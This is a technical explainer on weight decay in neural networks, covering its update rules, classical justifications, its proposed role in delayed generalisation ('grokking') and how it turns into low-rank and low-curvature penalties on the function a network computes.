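# Weight decay as a simplicity pressure on neural networks, and its role in late generalisation

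## What are weight decay and late generalisation?

Weight decay is a technique for training neural networks that shrinks all of the network's weights by a small fraction at every training step, on top of the change that reduces the error. It dates from the 1980s and is still standard. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) lists GPT-3 and LLaMA among the large language models trained with it. In late generalisation, or grokking, a network fits its training examples almost perfectly but fails on new examples for a long time before it begins to get those right as well. Researchers at OpenAI and Google described this pattern in 2022 in small networks trained on arithmetic, and weight decay has been a leading candidate for its cause since then.

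### Many weights, one set of answers

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that turns an input x into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and usually applies a simple nonlinear operation. The weights θ are the entries of these matrices. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) reduce a deep-learning system to four explicit parts: the network, a dataset, an objective that scores the network's outputs on that dataset, and a rule for updating the weights. The objective is the training loss L(θ), such as the average squared difference between outputs and correct answers. The test loss is the same measure on examples kept out of training, and the lower it is, the better the network generalises.

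The basic update rule is gradient descent. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights the opposite way:

θ ← θ − η∇L

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Most training runs use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates ∇L from a small random batch of examples.

Interpolation means fitting the training data exactly or almost exactly. Large networks can usually do this because they are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than training examples. One equation in two unknowns has a line of solutions, and the same counting holds for networks. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) considers a smooth network with n weights, one output number and d training examples, where n exceeds d. The zero-loss set, which contains all weight settings that fit the training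 data exactly, is then generically a smooth surface of dimension n − d, if any such settings exist ("generically" allows an arbitrarily small change to the data). With a million weights and ten thousand examples, the weights can move in 990,000 dimensions while the training loss stays at zero, but the outputs on new inputs may change a great deal.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The model is ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. The zero-loss set is the line w₁ + w₂ = 2, but only the point (1, 1) on that line gives the correct sum for every input. Musat started the weights at (−1, 1). The gradient is always parallel to (1, 1), so gradient descent raises both weights by the same amount and stops at about (0, 2). That model gets 1 + 1 right but computes 3 + 1 as 2. Its training loss is zero, so further training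 on the loss alone would not change the weights.

### The update rule, coupled and decoupled

Weight decay adds one term to the step:

θ ← θ − η∇L − ηλθ

Collecting terms gives (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L, so decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, it removes a thousandth of each weight per step, and a weight that receives no gradient halves in about 700 steps. In Musat's example, no gradient acts on the difference w₁ − w₂, so decay shrinks it from −2 towards zero, while the loss gradient holds the sum w₁ + w₂ close to 2. The weights move along the line from (0, 2) almost to (1, 1), and the model ends up adding correctly. In Musat's runs, the training loss was very low after about ten steps, while the test loss took a few hundred, and longer when λ was smaller.

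There are two ways to implement the extra term. The coupled form adds a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The gradient of this penalty is λθ, so plain gradient descent on the penalised loss takes the step written above. The decoupled form leaves the loss unchanged and shrinks the weights directly. Under plain gradient descent, the two forms give the same update.

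Momentum breaks the agreement. An optimiser with momentum steps along a running sum m of past gradients, which fades by a factor β at each step:

Coupled: m ← βm + ∇L + λθ, then θ ← θ − ηm

Decoupled: m ← βm + ∇L, then θ ← θ − ηm − ηλθ

Any term added to m acts again at strength β on the next step, β² on the one after, and so on, for a total strength of 1/(1 − β). The coupled form amplifies both the gradient and the decay in this way, while the decoupled form amplifies only the gradient. For slowly changing weights, decoupled decay is therefore 1 − β times as strong as coupled decay at the same λ, or a tenth as strong at the common setting β = 0.9. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) reports the same factor. Choosing a different λ largely compensates for the difference.

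With Adam, the optimiser behind most large models, no choice of λ does. Adam keeps a running average m̂ of each weight's gradient and another, v̂, of the squared gradient, and divides one by the root of the other, so that every weight has its own step size:

Coupled: θ ← θ − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε), with both averages taken over ∇L + λθ

Decoupled (AdamW): θ ← θ − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε) − ηλθ, with both averages taken over ∇L alone

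The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The coupled form also divides the decay term by √v̂, so a weight whose gradients are typically ten times larger than its neighbour's decays at roughly a tenth of the rate. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) proved that no penalty coefficient makes the coupled form reproduce the decoupled one when an optimiser rescales the weights unequally. Loshchilov and Hutter introduced AdamW for this reason and measured a 15% relative improvement in test error on image classification.

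The now common form of weight decay, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also uses, multiplies λ by the learning rate, but Loshchilov and Hutter do not. A λ of 0.1 can therefore shrink the weights by very different amounts in different papers.

### Two classical justifications

The textbook argument for weight decay is Bayesian. Suppose each weight has a Gaussian prior distribution with mean zero and variance τ². The most probable weights given the data then minimise the negative log-likelihood plus ‖θ‖²/(2τ²). If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this added term is the coupled penalty with λ = 1/τ². Kobayashi and colleagues call this argument the standard motivation. Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman (1990), in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, interpreted a related complexity penalty as an assumption about the prior distribution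 of the weights.

The other argument comes from *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (Krogh and Hertz, 1991), which works out the linear case completely. The network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and a "teacher" network of the same form, with weights u, supplies the correct answers. If there are fewer examples than weights, the training inputs span only part of weight space. The gradient is zero in directions outside that span, so without weight decay the weight components in those directions keep their initial values. With decay, they fade as e^(−λt), where t is training time. An infinitesimal decay therefore selects the smallest weight vector that fits the data, which in the linear case is the best choice on average.

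Krogh and Hertz then added random noise of variance σ² to the teacher's answers. Take a direction in weight space along which the training inputs vary by an amount A (an eigenvalue of their correlation matrix), and let u be the teacher's component in that direction. After long training the expected squared error there is

(λ²u² + σ²A) / (λ + A)²

With λ = 0 the error equals σ²/A, which is very large in directions where the inputs hardly vary, because the network fits the noise there. A positive λ limits the error from fitting noise but also pulls the true component towards zero. The error is smallest at λ = σ²/u², which doesn't depend on A, so after averaging over teachers the same decay strength is best for every direction.

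For a nonlinear network, Krogh and Hertz found a curved "valley" of zero-error solutions and argued that a small weight decay picks the one with the smallest norm. They could not prove that this solution generalises best, and appealed to Ockham's razor instead. They also concluded that one should not expect good generalisation with fewer examples than weights. However, deep learning has since produced overparameterised networks that, as Simon and colleagues put it, generalise better than the classical theories can guarantee or explain.

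Experiments count against the classical accounts too. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on datasets of various sizes. On the smaller ones, the network reached zero training error even with weight decay, yet weight decay still lowered the test error. Its benefit there therefore cannot come from preventing the network from fitting the training data. In another comparison, runs with different learning rates finished with the same training loss and the same weight norm but different test errors. Under the Gaussian-prior argument, a solution's quality depends only on those two quantities, so the runs should be equally good.

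Neither argument, as it stands, explains why a network would generalise only after a long delay. The prior describes where training should end, but not how it gets there. The noise-suppression argument requires noisy data, and late generalisation was first observed in data without noise. In a linear model, small weights are equivalent to a function that changes slowly with its input. But in a deep network, many weight settings can compute the same function, so the useful quantity is the function's representation cost, which is the smallest weight norm that can compute it.

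### The founding experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks to fill in the blanks of operation tables. Each table lists equations a ∘ b = c, where ∘ is an operation such as addition or division modulo 97, or the composition of permutations. Modular arithmetic wraps around like a clock, so 96 + 2 = 1 modulo 97. The network receives each element as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits and nothing to indicate numerical order, so it must infer the table's structure from the equations in the training set.

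The network was a small transformer, the architecture of today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights outside its symbol embeddings. The full table for division modulo 97 has 9,312 equations, and the network trained on half of them. It reached close to perfect accuracy on that half in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half, the test set, until about 100,000 steps, and its accuracy there came close to perfect only near one million. The test loss rose between step 100 and step 100,000 before it fell, so anyone who stopped training at the usual signs of overfitting would have missed the generalisation.

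The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. Removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50% on the table for permutations of five objects, when the training set held 25 to 30% of the equations. With plenty of data, the training and test curves moved more or less together. For one polynomial operation, the networks did not generalise within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table in the training set.

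Power and colleagues also compared training methods on the permutation table, running each for up to 100,000 steps. They varied the learning rate and batch size, added noise to the gradients or the weights, tried dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), and tried weight decay with λ = 1. Weight decay helped most, more than halving the number of examples needed compared with most other interventions. Decaying the weights towards their initial values instead of zero also helped, but less, so the researchers inferred that a prior favouring weights near zero explains only part of the benefit.

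This is evidence only about data efficiency. The famous million-step curve comes from a run with Adam and no weight decay, a setup that, according to the appendix, was chosen to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. The founding paper therefore shows that weight decay makes generalisation easier to reach, but that a network can also generalise late without it.

### Lazy and rich training

Much of the later theory turns on a distinction between two ways of fitting data. In lazy training the weights move so little that the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting point θ₀:

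f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradients ∇f(x; θ₀) act as fixed features, and training only changes how the network combines them. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that this behaviour results from scaling. In the paper's two-layer example, larger initial weights made training lazy, and the network still fitted the data but generalised worse. In rich training, the features change to suit the task. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) analysed how the scale of the initial weights controls the transition between the two regimes.

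Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that late generalisation is a transition from lazy to rich training within a single run. They produced examples with no weight decay in which the weight norm grew throughout. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proved that late generalisation can occur without weight decay (λ = 0) in the model it studies. Late generalisation therefore does not always require weight decay, but whether weight decay is the cause in the many runs that use it remains open.

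### The hypothesis

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) make the clearest case for weight decay in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*. Training first brings the network to a point in the zero-loss set, the set of weights with zero training loss, that generalises badly, as often happens after a lazy start. The loss gradient is then almost zero, but the decay term is not, and it slowly moves the weights along the zero-loss set towards smaller norm. Boursier and colleagues prove this for small λ under regularity conditions, but note that the proof alone does not imply that test loss improves. That conclusion also requires smaller weights to be associated with simpler functions, and simpler functions with better generalisation. The hypothesis is that after a network has fitted its training data, weight decay keeps simplifying its end-to-end function until that function generalises.

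## How does a penalty on weights become a penalty on the function?

Weight decay acts on the weights, but generalisation depends on the function they compute. Representation cost connects the two. A network that multiplies its input by one number u and then by another number v computes f(x) = uvx. With u = 6 and v = 1, it computes f(x) = 6x, and the squared norm of its weights is 37. With u = v = √6, it computes the same function, but the squared norm is 12.

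### Representation cost

Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021), in *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, write the representation cost of a function f in terms of the squared norm:

R(f) = min ‖θ‖², over all θ that compute f

In the example, R(6x) = 12. The definition turns a problem about weights into a problem about functions:

min over θ of [loss + (λ/2)‖θ‖²] = min over f of [loss + (λ/2)R(f)]

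To see why, sort all weight settings into groups, one group for each function. The loss depends only on the outputs, so it is the same throughout a group. The best member of a group is therefore the one with the smallest norm, which pays a penalty of (λ/2)R(f). All that remains is to pick the best group, and that is a search over functions. (Dai and colleagues write the penalty without the factor of ½, which only rescales λ.)

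The argument does not require the network to be linear, and *Feature Learning in L2-regularized DNNs* (Jacot, Hongler and colleagues, 2022) applies it to nonlinear networks. But it only restates the penalty on weights as a penalty R(f) on functions, and we can't tell which functions that penalty favours until someone works out R(f) for a particular architecture. The argument also concerns the lowest point of the penalised loss, which a training run may not reach.

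Which functions weight decay treats as simple depends partly on the architecture. Dai and colleagues compared networks of d layers that can all compute the same functions, the weighted sums β·x of the inputs. In a fully connected network, the smallest penalty on the weights that can produce a given β is d‖β‖^(2/d), so functions are ranked by the length of β, just as in a one-layer model. In a "diagonal" network, where each input passes through its own chain of weights before the last layer adds everything up, the smallest penalty is d times the sum of |βᵢ|^(2/d). With four layers, β = (1, 0) and β = (0.71, 0.71) both have a penalty of about 4 in the fully connected network. In the diagonal network their penalties are 4 and about 6.7, so weight decay there favours functions that use few inputs. In a convolutional network with full-width filters, the diagonal network's formula applies to the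 frequency components of β.

### Two numbers multiplied

Almost everything in the linear theory follows from one identity about two numbers:

½(u² + v²) = |uv| + ½(|u| − |v|)²

If the product uv has to equal w, the smallest possible value of (u² + v²)/2 is |w|, reached when u and v have the same size. Minimising over u and v therefore turns the squared penalty (λ/2)(u² + v²) on the two factors into an absolute-value penalty λ|w| on their product.

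The two kinds of penalty differ most near zero. The slope of w² vanishes as w approaches zero, so even a weak gradient from the data keeps w from reaching it, whereas the slope of |w| has the same size however small w gets. Suppose the loss is ½(w − s)², where s > 0 is the value that best fits the data. A single weight with penalty (λ/2)w² settles at s/(1 + λ), which is never zero. A product with penalty λ|w| settles at s − λ if s > λ, and at exactly zero otherwise.

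This may seem odd, since weight decay removes the same fraction of every weight, large or small. Left to itself, it would shrink all products in proportion and eliminate none of them. The difference comes from the loss gradient. The gradient with respect to u is the error multiplied by v, so it weakens as the factors shrink. With u = v, gradient flow (gradient descent in the limit of very small steps) gives

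du/dt = (s − u²)u − λu = u(s − λ − u²)

Near zero, the data term and the decay term are both proportional to u, so whether u grows or shrinks depends on whether s is larger than λ, however small u is. If s is below λ, u keeps shrinking towards zero, and if s is above λ, u² settles at s − λ. A single weight behaves differently because its data term does not shrink as the weight approaches zero.

### Two matrices multiplied

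We can split a matrix W into independent channels. Each channel takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a number σ, and outputs the result along one direction of the output space. The numbers σ are the singular values of W, and we write the decomposition as W = USVᵀ, where S has the singular values on its diagonal. The rank of W is the number of nonzero singular values, so a low-rank matrix responds to only a few directions of its input. The nuclear norm ‖W‖∗ is the sum of the singular values.

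Srebro, Rennie and Jaakkola, in *Maximum-Margin Matrix Factorization* (2004), give the matrix version of the identity. For every way of writing W as a product ABᵀ,

½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) ≥ ‖W‖∗

and some factorisation achieves equality. The proof takes two steps. The nuclear norm equals the trace of UᵀABᵀV, which the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds by ‖A‖‖B‖, and a product of two numbers is never more than the average of their squares. To reach equality, split each singular value evenly between the factors, with A = U√S and B = V√S. As Kobayashi and colleagues show, equality holds whenever AᵀA = BᵀB. Such a pair of matrices is called balanced.

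So R(W) = 2‖W‖∗ for a two-layer linear network, and decaying both factors at strength λ amounts to adding λ‖W‖∗ to the loss. The nuclear norm ‖W‖∗ is a standard substitute for rank, which is non-convex and hard to minimise directly. Because the nuclear norm is convex, adding it to a convex loss gives a problem with no bad local minima.

Srebro and colleagues, who wanted to predict missing entries in tables such as film ratings, also connected the norm to generalisation. For a table of yes-or-no labels, they bounded the share of wrong predictions over the whole table by two main terms. The first is the share of observed entries that the model does not get right by a safe margin. The second grows in proportion to the nuclear norm and shrinks as the number of observed entries rises. The bound assumes that the observed entries are a uniformly random sample. Within that setting, it explains why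 a solution with smaller weights should do better on unseen cases, which the hypothesis about late generalisation needs.

Products of two weight matrices are common in practice. An attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text, multiplies its key and query matrices with no nonlinear operation in between, and does the same with its value and projection matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large model with fewer resources by freezing the original weights and training only an added product ABᵀ. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (2025) applies the same identity to LoRA, where weight decay on A and B is equivalent to a nuclear-norm penalty on the update, whose rank cannot exceed the width of the factors.

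Li and Huang (2026), in *Task-Driven Kernel Flows*, extend the idea to the last layer of a nonlinear network, which multiplies a matrix of features by a matrix of output weights. They prove that when both matrices are penalised, the feature matrix at any stable end point has a rank no higher than the number of outputs. Their model is idealised because it treats the features as free variables and penalises them directly, whereas real weight decay penalises the weights that produce the features.

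### A worked example

Let the loss be ½‖W − S‖², where the target S has singular values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and λ = 0.3. The best W has the same singular vectors as S, so the problem separates into five single-variable problems, each with the solution given above.

| Singular value of the target | W is one matrix | W is a product of two matrices |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
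| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Rank | 5 | 4 |

With a single matrix, the penalty divides every value by 1.3. The proportions and the rank stay the same for any λ. With the product, the penalty subtracts 0.3 from every value and reduces the smallest to zero. At λ = 0.5 the product would have rank three, while the single matrix would still have rank five. A drawback of the subtraction is that it pulls the largest value further from its target than the division does.

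Kobayashi and colleagues ran gradient descent on two 5-by-5 matrices with these target values. As they raised λ, the singular values of the product fell along straight lines and reached zero one after another, smallest first. They point out that the hidden layer is wide enough to represent the whole target, so the decay, rather than the size of the network, limits the rank.

Getting the same effect in a matrix that stands alone requires an explicit penalty on its singular values. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) does this with a decoupled update that subtracts from the singular values directly instead of shrinking the weights in proportion. In language models with 124 to 500 million parameters, the resulting matrices compressed better to low rank than those from ordinary weight decay, at the same validation loss.

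### More than two layers

If L numbers multiply to w, the sum of their squares is at least L|w|^(2/L), with equality when they all have the same size. Dai and colleagues proved the corresponding result for a fully connected linear network with L layers:

R(W) = L · (σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …)

This requires every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) notes that a narrower layer also puts a hard limit on the rank.

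The sum is a power of the Schatten quasi-norm of order 2/L. For L = 2 it is the nuclear norm. As L grows, the exponent 2/L approaches zero, so the contribution of each non-zero singular value approaches 1. A singular value of 0.01 contributes 0.01 to the sum when L = 2, about 0.40 when L = 10 and about 0.91 when L = 100. In the limit, the sum equals the number of non-zero singular values, which is the rank.

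Depth therefore strengthens the preference for low rank. With two layers, a matrix with one singular value of 2 has the same penalty as a matrix with two singular values of 1. With four layers, the penalty is 5.7 for the rank-one matrix and 8 for the rank-two matrix. A single-output network is an exception because its matrix already has rank one, so extra fully connected layers do not change which functions the penalty favours.

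The drawback of depth is that the penalty is no longer convex. When all L factors have the same size u, gradient flow becomes

du/dt = (s − u^L)u^(L−1) − λu

For L ≥ 3, the data term vanishes faster than the decay term as u approaches zero, so a small enough channel always shrinks to zero, however large s is. In the worked example with three matrices and λ = 0.3, the targets 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 have no stable value other than zero. The target 0.8 has two stable values, zero and about 0.39. A channel that starts above roughly 0.07 ends at 0.39, and one that starts lower ends at zero. Zero has a slightly lower penalised loss, 0.320 against 0.324. The overall minimum therefore keeps only the largest singular value, at about 0.65, but a training run that starts from ordinary weights could easily keep two.

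Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, classify every point where the gradient is zero in problems of this kind, with squared loss and a fully known target. With two factors, each such point is either a global minimum or a strict saddle, where the penalised loss curves downwards in some direction. Gradient descent from a random start almost never gets stuck at a strict saddle, so it finds a global minimum. With three or more factors, there can also be local minima that are not global. The effect of weight decay in a deep linear network therefore depends on where training starts as well as on λ.

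Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, studied how the minimum changes as λ rises, in the limit of unlimited data. The network loses its singular directions one at a time, in an order determined by the structure of the data. With one hidden layer, each singular value shrinks continuously to zero, but in deeper networks it drops to zero abruptly. In the three-matrix example, the best value for the target 0.8 drops from 0.4 straight to zero as λ passes about 0.295. A small increase in decay strength can therefore remove a substantial feature. Ladewig and colleagues found numerical signs that nonlinear networks behave similarly, but only to some extent.

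### When the two penalties coincide

The results so far describe the cheapest factorisation of a given matrix. A network in the middle of training has no particular reason to be using the cheapest factorisation, so it isn't obvious that weight decay puts any pressure on rank before training has converged. Kobayashi and colleagues addressed this question for the product of two matrices, comparing two objectives:

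Weight penalty: L(ABᵀ) + (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

Nuclear-norm penalty: L(W) + λ‖W‖∗, with W = ABᵀ

Their first theorem applies to any differentiable L, convex or not, with positive λ. The matrices A and B form a local minimum of the weight-penalised loss exactly when they are balanced and W is a local minimum of the nuclear-norm problem among matrices of a rank that the factors can represent. Earlier results had mostly dealt with global minima, which training on a realistic loss may never find. The theorem implies that splitting a matrix into two factors and decaying them adds no bad local minima, and that the pressure towards low rank applies at every local minimum.

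To prove balance at such points, let G be the negative gradient of L with respect to W. Where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero, λA = GB and λB = GᵀA. Multiplying the first equation on the left by Aᵀ and substituting the transpose of the second gives λAᵀA = AᵀGB = λBᵀB, so AᵀA = BᵀB because λ > 0.

The second theorem concerns the course of training. Under gradient flow the two factors obey

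dA/dt = GB − λA

dB/dt = GᵀA − λB

The loss contributes the same amount, AᵀGB + BᵀGᵀA, to the growth of AᵀA and to the growth of BᵀB. It cancels from their difference, which leaves only the decay:

AᵀA − BᵀB = (initial difference) · e^(−2λt)

Kobayashi and colleagues also bounded the gap between the two penalties by a multiple of the square root of this imbalance. The gap therefore closes exponentially, at a rate of at least λ, as long as the norms of A and B stay bounded. Under gradient flow, they do so for any loss that has a lower bound, as the usual ones do, but they may not for an objective that can fall without limit, such as some rewards in reinforcement learning.

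The rate at which the imbalance decays depends on neither the data nor the size of the remaining error. Without weight decay, the imbalance would keep its initial value throughout training. Under this theorem, the weight penalty therefore turns into a nuclear-norm penalty while the network is still learning, and convergence is not required. Large language models typically stop training while the loss is still falling, before reaching a stationary point, so a theory about minima alone would not apply to them.

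The imbalance shrinks exponentially, but the time this takes is proportional to 1/λ. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 1, the imbalance halves about every 350 steps. At λ = 0.1, a common setting for language models, it takes about 3,500 steps. A short run with weak decay could therefore end before the two penalties have converged.

The theorem also does not imply that the rank has fallen by the time the gap closes. In the worked example with two matrices, where λ is 0.3, the imbalance decays as e^(−0.6t). The smallest singular value, whose target is 0.2, eventually decays as e^(−0.2t), a third of that rate. A singular value whose target is just below λ decays much more slowly still. Training may also follow a different path from that of a single matrix trained with an explicit nuclear-norm penalty. Kobayashi and colleagues note that the two may reach different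 solutions even though they have the same local minima.

The exact formula applies to plain gradient flow. When Kobayashi and colleagues added momentum, gradient noise and decoupled weight decay, the imbalance still decayed exponentially, but only to a level that depends on the noise and the momentum. They have no such guarantee for AdamW, although in a small transformer the imbalance still vanished at a rate that followed λ, and the rank of the products fell.

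As with products of two matrices, the layers of a deep linear network become balanced exponentially fast, and the same paper bounds the gap to the Schatten penalty in this case. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, analysed the end points of gradient descent on deep networks with a weight penalty, and found equal norms across layers and a bias towards low rank.

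They also trained two networks on separate tasks whose inputs were nearly orthogonal, then added the weights of one to the weights of the other. The combined network performed as well on each training set as the network trained on it. Jacot and colleagues' analysis helps to explain why this can work. Any part of a weight matrix that acts only on directions the previous layer never produces on the training data adds to the norm without affecting the loss, so it is zero at a minimum of the penalised loss. So neither network responds to the directions the other uses. Krogh and Hertz described the same process for a single linear layer, where decay removes any component of the weights orthogonal to the training inputs.

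### One-way jumps to lower rank

Gradient descent in a deep linear network can get stuck at a local minimum whose rank is higher than necessary. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, asked whether the randomness of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can help it escape. They studied matrix completion, in which the network is trained on some entries of a matrix and must predict the rest. This is possible if the true matrix has low rank, so the best local minimum is the one with the smallest rank that still fits the observed entries.

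Some local minima have too low a rank to fit the data. A small λ avoids these, because training then fits the data first and reduces the norm afterwards. Other local minima fit the data but have a higher rank than necessary. There is no easy way to avoid these, because finding the lowest-rank fit is NP-hard in general.

Wang and Jacot proved that SGD can move from higher rank to lower rank but not back. For each rank r, they defined a region of weight space that contains all the minima of rank r or less. The weights in this region are approximately balanced, have a rank of approximately r or less, and are bounded in norm. If λ and the learning rate η are small enough, SGD never leaves the region after entering it. From any starting point, SGD has a positive probability of entering the region within on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps, so it always enters eventually.

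A jump happens when SGD, by chance, draws entries from only r columns of the matrix for many steps in a row. The weights that serve the other columns receive no gradient, so weight decay shrinks them almost to zero. When SGD samples the missing columns again, the gradient along a very small singular direction is weaker than the decay in a network with three or more layers, as in the equation for du/dt above, so the direction does not grow back.

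Both weight decay and sampling noise are necessary here. Without decay, the noise disappears once the network fits every example exactly, because no single example then produces a gradient. Decay leaves a small error at every minimum, so the steps keep fluctuating. The result also conflicts with the common simplification of SGD as gradient descent plus Gaussian noise, because such noise could carry the weights from any minimum to any other, including back to one of higher rank.

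The theorem has serious limits as an account of ordinary training, most of which Wang and Jacot state. The proof assumes that each entry is drawn independently, but in practice SGD usually goes through a shuffled dataset and sees every example once per pass, so a long run without certain columns may be impossible. The waiting times can also be very long. For a two-by-two matrix and a run of 50 steps, the guaranteed probability of reaching rank one is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. Jumps can be far more frequent than this lower bound, and Wang and Jacot observed some in a two-by-two matrix-completion experiment, but only with large values of λ and η.

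Since every region is absorbing, including the one for rank one, SGD eventually ends up at rank one or below, even when the true matrix has a higher rank. Wang and Jacot therefore recommend training for long enough, but not too long. In this model, the pressure towards simplicity improves generalisation for a while, then starts to remove structure that the data contain.

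## What counts as a simple function for a nonlinear network?

In a linear network, the representation cost depends only on the singular values of one matrix. No single matrix describes the function a nonlinear network computes, so the function's cost has to depend on other properties, such as how much it bends.

### One neuron

The most common nonlinear operation is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A single ReLU neuron adds

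a · max(0, w·x + b)

to the output, where w contains its input weights, a is its output weight and b is a constant called the bias. Multiplying w and b by a positive number c and dividing a by c leaves this function unchanged but changes the norm. The identity for two numbers from the linear case gives the minimum:

½(a² + ‖w‖²) ≥ |a|‖w‖, with equality when |a| = ‖w‖

For a network with one hidden layer, weight decay therefore acts on the function like a penalty of λ times the sum of |aᵢ|‖wᵢ‖ over all neurons. Like the absolute-value penalty on a product of two numbers, this ℓ1 penalty can remove a neuron altogether. But it doesn't measure the number of neurons, since splitting one neuron into two copies with half the output each leaves the sum the same.

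Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, used this fact to work out which functions a network with any number of neurons can represent with small weights. The answer also applies to finite networks, because N + 1 hidden neurons are enough to reach the minimum on N training examples. Their penalty leaves out the biases.

### One input

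With a single input, a neuron is flat on one side of the point x = −b/w and has slope aw on the other. The slope changes by |a||w| at that point, which is exactly the neuron's cost. For a whole function, Savarese and colleagues proved that

½R(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

The integral is the total variation of the slope, meaning the total size of its increases and decreases. The second term matters for functions that are nearly straight. The line f(x) = x has no bends, but a ReLU network needs two neurons to compute it, as max(0, x) − max(0, −x), and their total penalty is 2.

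Suppose the training data are the four points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The slope has to be 0 somewhere between the first two points and 2 somewhere between the last two, so the total change in slope is at least 2 for every fit. Joining the points with straight lines gives slopes of 0, 1 and 2, which achieves this minimum. A fit that dips to −1 at x = 0.5 on its way to the second point has a total change of 6. Weight decay therefore discourages more bending than the data require.

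However, it does not determine where the required bends go. A function with a single bend at x = 1.5, where the slope jumps from 0 to 2, also fits all four points at a cost of 2. So does a function that follows the parabola (x − 1)² between 1 and 2 and continues in straight lines on either side. At x = 1.5, straight-line interpolation gives 0.5, the single-bend function gives 0 and the parabola gives 0.25. Savarese and colleagues proved that straight-line interpolation always minimises the cost, but that other functions generally do too. They also trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden neurons on the same ten points with a very small penalty. Both networks reached the minimum cost of 4.35 but computed different functions.

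Lazy training, by contrast, amounts to fitting a linear model on fixed features. Such models, known as kernel methods, produce smooth functions, as Ongie and Parhi note in *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026). A classic example penalises the integral of f″ squared, which is infinite for a function with a sharp corner. The total-variation penalty is no larger for a sharp corner than for a gradual curve with the same change of slope. A network that can move its bends can therefore fit a function with a few abrupt changes while keeping the penalty small.

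### Penalising the biases

Many treatments leave the biases out of the penalty on the assumption that they make little difference. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, showed that they do make a difference to the minimum. With its bias included, a neuron costs |a|√(w² + b²). Since its bend is at x = −b/w, this equals the change of slope multiplied by √(1 + x²). If the network also has a linear term that the penalty ignores, the cost of a function is

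½R(f) = ∫ √(1 + x²) |f″(x)| dx

Bends far from zero now cost more than bends close to it. The three fits from the example no longer tie:

| Fit to the four points | Prediction at x = 1.5 | Cost without biases | Cost with biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines, bends at 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.65 |
| Parabola between 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 3.62 |
| One bend at 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 3.61 |

The data fix the average position of the bending at 1.5 in all three cases. Because √(1 + x²) curves upwards, spreading the bending around that average gives a larger penalty than concentrating it there. The penalties differ by only about 1%, so the pressure towards concentrated bending is weak in this example.

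Boursier and Flammarion proved that the fit with the smallest penalty is unique and has at most n − 1 bends for n data points. They also proved that it has the fewest bends of any function that fits the data, provided the data contain no long stretch that curves in one direction. Six consecutive points on a parabola are enough to violate this condition, and the paper gives a counterexample to the result without it. In an experiment with 200 hidden neurons, the network with penalised biases learned a function with two bends, the fewest possible for its data. The network with unpenalised biases had neurons bending in many places, and its function was almost smooth where the other had a corner.

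When the initial weights were small, both versions found functions with few bends, which Boursier and Flammarion attribute to an implicit pressure from gradient descent itself. They say it is unclear whether having few bends helps generalisation, because the known bounds depend on the norm, not the number of neurons.

### Many inputs

With many inputs, a ReLU neuron bends along a whole hyperplane, the set of points where w·x + b = 0. Its cost is still the change of slope across the bend. Ongie, Willett, Soudry and Srebro found the cost of a general function, which Ongie and Parhi derive again for a network with an unpenalised linear term:

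½R(f) = c · ‖𝓡(−Δ)^((d+1)/2) f‖

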